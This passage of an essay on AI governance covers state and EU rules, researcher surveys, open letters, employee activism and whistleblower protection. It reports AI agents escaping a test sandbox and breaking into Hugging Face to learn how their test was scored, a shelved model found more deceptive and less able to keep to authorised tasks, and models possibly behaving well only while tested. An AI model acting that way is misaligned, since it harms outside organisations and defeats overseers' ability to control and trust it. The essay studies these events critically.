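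SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. The main threat to SB 53 is federal. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* described a renewed effort by the industry's supporters in late 2025 to override state AI laws, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

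Some critics think companies want such rules for selfish reasons. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture". According to Fortune (2026), he means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei had already answered similar criticism in October 2025 by pointing out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025). That is a fair reply about SB 53, because the law's heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

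### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models and called for a code of practice to explain how to meet those duties. The European Commission chose independent experts, most of them academics, to chair the drafting. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair of another group. About a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part in the consultation.

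The chairs published the final text in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control;
- cyberattacks;
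- harmful manipulation of people.

They must normally also let independent evaluators test the models, though with exceptions. On this point the Code goes further than SB 53.

The Act binds every company that offers such a model in the European Union, but signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. The duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

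Legislators had decided there would be rules before the chairs began, so the chairs influenced only what the rules said. Few scientists have had such a direct part in writing a regulation since NIH adopted the Asilomar biologists' draft in 1975. But companies commented on every draft, and some items disappeared. An early draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks developers had to assess, and the final list omits it.

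### Advice between governments

At the 2023 summit, governments also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by Bengio. The first full International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts and backed by 30 countries, appeared in early 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report summarises evidence but does not recommend policies, so it is not binding on anyone.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, called it the best summary of evidence available but argued that summarising research differs from getting experts to agree. He found no established body that builds such agreement for AI. He proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, should try, using methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors argue until they agree or describe their remaining differences in standard terms. Bommasani acknowledged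 that the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies, but thought it could manage the conflict of interest.

He did not trust the international summits to produce scientific agreement, because politics dominates them. At the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of AI threats to all of humanity. At the 2025 summit in Paris, her successor, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety."

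Britain and the United States set up government institutes in 2023 to test advanced models, and several other countries copied them. The institutes give governments their own experts, but they generally test models with the companies' agreement and cannot block a release. The British and American institutes changed their names in 2025, and the American one dropped the word "safety". In 2026 the American government told its institute to stop publishing evaluations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The First Fable*. The institute's scientists can still advise officials, but outsiders cannot check the scientists' findings. Secrecy also limited the physicists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

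Governments can act quickly when they choose to. In June 2026 the United States restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting to find common ground in research. It led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that updates one from 2025. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. They added a priority, preparing society to withstand AI failures and misuse, because attempts to prevent harm had not been enough. A companion report covers AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and sets out principles such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

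The Consensus creates no obligations, which helps explain how American and Chinese competitors could agree on it. The Consensus also concludes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases, a rule requiring companies to use these methods would have helped more than further research.

### Disagreement without an agreed measure

AI researchers disagree about the danger far more than atmospheric chemists disagreed about CFCs by 1988. In late 2023 Katja Grace, who had written the case studies of Szilard and Asilomar, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put it at 10 percent or more. Estimates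 of timing were also unstable. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, whereas a survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. Many forecasters have since chosen much earlier dates.

People who work closely with the technology can be more worried than the median. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads a safety research group at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think such numbers are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. These figures are opinions, even when they come from a large survey.

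Nobody has an instrument for AI like those that NASA flew into the ozone hole. Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* why one is hard to build. Most AI research shows that a system can do something, but a safety researcher has to show that a system will not do something, even when an attacker provokes it. An advanced system might also behave well only while people are testing it, so a good result could be misleading.

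Outside checks could help but are rare. Navaie examined ten papers on making AI follow human intentions and found none that cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but he calculated that the share of all such papers citing an independent test is unlikely to exceed 28 percent. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations.

Some organisations grade the companies instead. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. Mistral has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection shows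 that the grades depend on opinions about what a safe company should do, so they can't be checked by repeating a measurement, as an ozone reading can.

Governments do not always need a measurement to make a rule. They relied on calculations when they agreed to cut CFCs in 1987. But by then a single international assessment had made the basic chemistry hard to dispute, whereas the AI reports record disagreement on the central question.

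### How much evidence to require

In 2024 Bommasani, Li and 15 others argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that strong policy measures should require correspondingly strong evidence of risk. Their main reason was that rules based on guesses can do harm and divert effort from more likely dangers.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that a high standard of proof can keep the necessary evidence from being collected. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. An unprecedented disaster has no earlier cases to serve as evidence. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, for example, a run of successful launches had reassured engineers.

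Casper and colleagues also compared the demand for more evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco industry, and pointed out that the article did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies. One of the five was Li, who had co-founded an AI company. The article should have disclosed these ties, but Li's are weak evidence of a plan to delay, because the group she helped to lead the following year recommended that California require companies to disclose more.

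The two sides disagree less about immediate steps than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues listed 15 things governments could do to produce evidence, and the 2024 group had also called for incident reporting and outside testing. SB 53 fits both positions because it mainly requires companies to disclose information. It is harder to decide what to do if that information is alarming but not conclusive. The Asilomar biologists began with strict rules and relaxed them as test results came in. They could do so because the rules burdened them little and the tests took only a few years.

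In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI doing AI research. But they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, and see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

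Their advice is useful under many forecasts, and the Singapore Consensus had also given resilience more attention. But the advice helps less if those who fear a sudden loss of control are right, because institutions would have little time to adapt.

### How the AI safety community gained influence

Researchers worried about AI catastrophe gained a hearing without an agreed measure of the risk. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how, describing an epistemic community that grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. The community's members recruited people through online forums and career advice, made forecasts, did safety research and ran prize competitions. Sympathetic donors gave large sums to support this work. Recruits then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

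Ahmed and colleagues warned that the community's moral convictions are tied to its claims to knowledge. That alone does not discredit it, since Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community includes shared values. The definition also includes shared tests of validity, and here the problem is more serious, because forecasts and forum arguments can persuade members without giving outsiders a way to check them. Access explains much of the community's influence, although members' warnings also gained credibility as AI improved. Hinton and Bengio instead drew their influence from reputations they had built before they began warning about AI.

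### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by people who thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, and many safety researchers regarded it as an ally. The Center for AI Safety, which had collected the signatures of Anthropic's founders in 2023, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers objected that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

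In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers accused Anthropic of promoting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. They also objected that in February it had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. In June, however, Anthropic had called for an industry-wide "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

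The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Safety campaigners such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signers by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hinton and Bengio were not among the names displayed on its website.

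People with such different aims could agree because the statement proposed no rule. Some would have wanted a ban on self-improving AI, while others would have wanted fewer restrictions on everyone. A few also had business interests, including Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), its value fell from about $1.76 trillion on the first day towards $1 trillion by the end of the month. Investors had many possible reasons to sell, and Anthropic's prospectus had already warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

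Asked about Anthropic's wider break with the safety movement, a company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could also succeed commercially. The spokesperson said, "We remain true to our vision", and did not mention the promise to pause.

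## AI researchers as employees and outside evaluators

Employees of AI companies can at least slow the work by refusing to do it, while most signers of the public letters on AI could not have stopped a company from training a model. Since 2018 employees have organised over military contracts, over agreements that kept them silent, and once over who should run their company. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown of AI development. Independent evaluators have less control, because they need a company's permission to test its models or investigate its incidents.

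### Bargaining power in 2020

In 2020 Belfield attributed the successes of AI activists to a shared culture and to companies' need for scarce specialists. He took from labour economics a list of conditions that help employees win disputes with managers, and thought that AI staff met most of them:

- Companies could not easily replace skilled researchers or keep going with a skeleton crew.
- Demand exceeded supply, so even specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
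- Firms that sold to the public, such as Google, had to worry about bad publicity.
- Staff were willing to act. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

AI researchers also had weaknesses. Few belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say even after leaving. Belfield expected universities to train many more specialists, which would reduce each one's power unless demand grew as fast. He also thought a larger workforce might be less united because its members would not all have attended the same few conferences. He left open whether the successes would continue.

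Belfield suggested that military AI in the United States needed the consent of the government, company managers and employees, so employees could block it. Employees have that power only if the government cannot hire another company instead.

### Project Maven

In March 2018 news reports revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that ruled out designing weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract, partly because it lacked some of the required certifications.

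Google gave its staff less than they had asked for, since it completed the existing contract and said it would keep working with the armed forces in other ways. But there is good evidence that the employees had influence, because Google had defended the project until they protested, and no regulator or large customer was pressing it to stop.

After the protest, other companies, chiefly the data-analysis firm Palantir, took over the work, so the armed forces still got the technology. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in one day of the 2026 war on Iran. The system reportedly used a model from Anthropic.

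In 2018 Google employees also objected to a censored search engine for China, which the company later abandoned. Belfield quotes two anonymous organisers who warned that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### The threat to leave OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used their bargaining power to defend their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. He was back within a week, and most of the directors left.

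Belfield was right that losing nearly all its researchers would do a company serious harm. But researchers' scarcity doesn't make it possible to predict what they will demand. Many OpenAI employees were loyal to Altman, and they also had money at stake, because the company had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. The staff used their power to overrule the board that was supposed to be able to restrain the company.

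### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. not to use contracts or the loss of shares to stop people criticising a company over risks;
2. to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
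3. to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

A few weeks earlier the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who did not promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who signed the June letter, had refused to make that promise, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the agreements. It did so before the letter came out, so the credit belongs to the people who talked to Vox and to the resulting publicity.

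California's SB 53 later met part of the letter's second demand by requiring large developers to give some of their staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The governor's experts had recommended whistleblower protection, which the letter had already helped make a familiar proposal. The law does not meet the fourth demand, because it does not protect people who go to the press.

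### The letter on military use

In early 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing, and warned that the government was trying to play the companies off against one another.

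On 27 February the government moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and that evening OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. A few days later, after criticism from the public and some of its staff, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. The employees may have helped improve the contract, but they did not get the joint refusal they had asked for. In September a federal appeals court upheld the label, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

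In 2018, Google's staff needed to persuade only Google. By 2026, several companies could supply the government with AI, and the government was prepared to punish a company that refused.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow everyone at once.

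The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it. The statement does not describe the tools for a slowdown, but each company and country would need some way to check that the others were complying.

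Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 superintelligence letter for lacking a plan, had since joined OpenAI. He signed the new statement because he thought a plan was needed in case anyone ever had to slow AI down. He suggested that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start.

The statement had 1,134 signatures soon after it appeared, calculated from the count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. Just under half of the early signers worked for Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn figures for workforce size, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI signed.

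The signers were a small minority of the workforce but included many of its leaders:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of its other founders;
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI;
- Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division;
- Anca Dragan, who leads work on safety at Google DeepMind.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

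Managers and staff had opposed each other over Project Maven, but this time they made the same request to the government. None of the signers promised to stop working if officials did nothing, so they relied on their authority as experts, although many of them also controlled the work and several had the power to do more than sign. Their warning was more credible than most because a slowdown would hurt their own companies. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

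Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger. He compared its opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", to engineers using similarly mild language about a bridge that some of them expected to collapse. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and necessary to get so many important people to sign.

Four days before the statement came out, a group of companies led by Microsoft published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison lists Nvidia and Amazon among the 235 companies that signed, and OpenAI joined later. A slowdown would be harder to enforce if many people already had capable models on their own computers, so OpenAI was supporting two requests that work against each other.

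### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

The statement does not mention the break-in and was probably already in preparation when it happened, since organisers had to agree on wording with OpenAI and collect more than a thousand signatures. In early June, Anthropic had asked for a similar option to slow down. The break-in more likely helped the statement by making the danger concrete to the public and to people who had not yet signed. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

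OpenAI then let METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that hundreds of agents had taken part and concluded that they had mainly wanted to find out how their test was scored. Early news reports had said they were trying to steal the answers. The correction is useful because a company that misunderstands why its agents broke the rules may fix the wrong problem.

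Scientists could detect illegal production of CFC-11 from their own monitoring stations without any factory's permission, but METR cannot study what happens inside an AI company unless the company shares its records. On 12 September, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. This would be a great improvement, but OpenAI could still withdraw the access.

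### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety and one of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, said the model had not met the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

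This was a real use of control over the work, because a valuable product did not go on sale after safety researchers tested it. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. No evidence links the decision to the July statement, which asked the government for tools but did not ask companies to hold back models. The break-in is a more likely reason for OpenAI's caution.

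The day after the Reuters report, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other organisations' systems. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the report arrived during Altman's speech at a product launch. Staff warnings evidently carried more weight after the incident than before it.

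### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

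1. controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well;
4. a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

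The accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves.

| Subject | What the July signers asked for | What the accord provides |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The US government, working with other countries | Six American companies |
| Purpose | The ability to slow automated AI development everywhere | Better safety controls within each company |
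| Speed of development | Tools for setting the pace | No provision for slowing down |
| Outside checks | Not specified | An auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Legal force | Not specified | None, though the text allows that laws may follow |

The two documents have little in common, and nothing known about the accord's origins links it to the statement. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had discussed it with the Speaker of the House of Representatives the week before at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the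 others agreed to it.

The promise to stop models from breaking into other systems responds to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The clause on outside evaluators resembles what OpenAI offered on 12 September, after METR's investigation. METR showed that an outside body could do such work, and may therefore have influenced the text more than the 1,300 employees did.

The statement may still have contributed to the meeting that produced the accord. Altman said in July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) presents the meeting as a response to technology leaders who had suggested slowing down. But the accord could also have been a way to head off stricter rules, since it let David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, announce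 that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Even without the statement, the break-ins would probably have led to a similar voluntary agreement.

After their presidents met in September, the United States and China announced talks on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, Axios reported. This was the closest thing to the signers' international request, but no published evidence shows that the statement prompted the talks.

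In December the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's promises. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, they must do the following by 31 December:

- form an internal team to monitor safety;
- hire an outside auditor;
- announce a timetable for technical controls.

The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it.

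### The three dismissals

Around the beginning of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

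Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, gave their own account:

- Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the break-in. He said he had followed OpenAI's policies as they stood, at a time when the company was still writing them.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. He said that directors and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
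- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

They also denied leaking information to a news site that had reported on OpenAI's research.

The two accounts differ mainly over what the rules allowed. The researchers did not deny that they had dealt with outsiders or that Wang had opened the email. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so the public cannot tell whether it enforced an existing policy or punished conduct it had previously accepted. Both accounts could be partly true. There may have been a real breach, and the company may also have left its staff unsure how to work with an evaluator.

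The researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and write clear rules for dealing with safety organisations. The fear among colleagues may be the most serious consequence of the dismissals. Some scientists who signed Szilard's petition in 1945 lost their security clearances, which did not encourage others to protest.

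The July statement used the term "pacing," which Wang had introduced. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed it. Her connection to the statement does not show that the company punished her for it, since OpenAI had endorsed the statement and employed many of the other signers.

### What whistleblower law covers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the danger or violation exists. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove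 that it would have taken the same action without the report.

This part of the law protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not protect reports to journalists, the public or independent evaluators such as METR, and it does not protect contractors.

SB 53 would therefore have done little for Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. It also would not have covered Balesni's talks with other companies. The law would have applied if either had lost his job for telling a manager about a qualifying danger, but they do not claim this in their letter. It would not have protected Wang for opening an email by accident.

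Other laws protect employees who report crimes or breaches of regulations. They are of limited use to safety researchers, who often worry about conduct that is dangerous but legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, proposed federal protection for people who report AI dangers even if no law has been broken. Clear written permission to share information with evaluators would have helped these three researchers more.

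### What weakens employees' leverage

Competition limits what staff can achieve within one company. OpenAI's employees could force it to change course only while a rival's products could not replace theirs. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors while the dangerous work continues elsewhere. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down but each has a reason to keep going. Fear of China also puts pressure on governments. A private agreement among the companies might break competition law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out, which is one reason to involve the government.

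Leaving a company over safety can even add to the competition. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and their company became one of its strongest rivals. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, publicly complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and then joined Anthropic. Such moves transfer skill from one developer to another. They may improve the industry if the second company is more careful, but they don't reduce the amount of dangerous work.

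Shares give staff a financial reason to want their company to grow quickly, and in 2024 OpenAI's agreements also used shares to keep people quiet. But employees who have already sold shares can be more independent, because they can afford to resign. The effect probably depends on timing, since staff who are waiting to sell have the most to lose from a public quarrel. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were raising or preparing to raise very large sums in 2026.

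Secrecy makes it hard for employees to prove what they say. Outsiders cannot check a warning about an unreleased model, and an employee who supplies the evidence may break a contract. Outside evaluators risk losing the access that informs their criticism if they criticise a company too harshly, but nobody has reason to trust them if they are too gentle.

AI may do the most to weaken employees' bargaining power. Belfield's argument depended on companies needing skilled people they could not quickly replace. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. The staff who choose research directions and check the results are still hard to replace, and each of them may now matter more. But a company whose models can do most of the research could continue through a strike that would have stopped it in 2020. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that people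 might lose control of automated research, which would also leave its signers with less work they could refuse to do.
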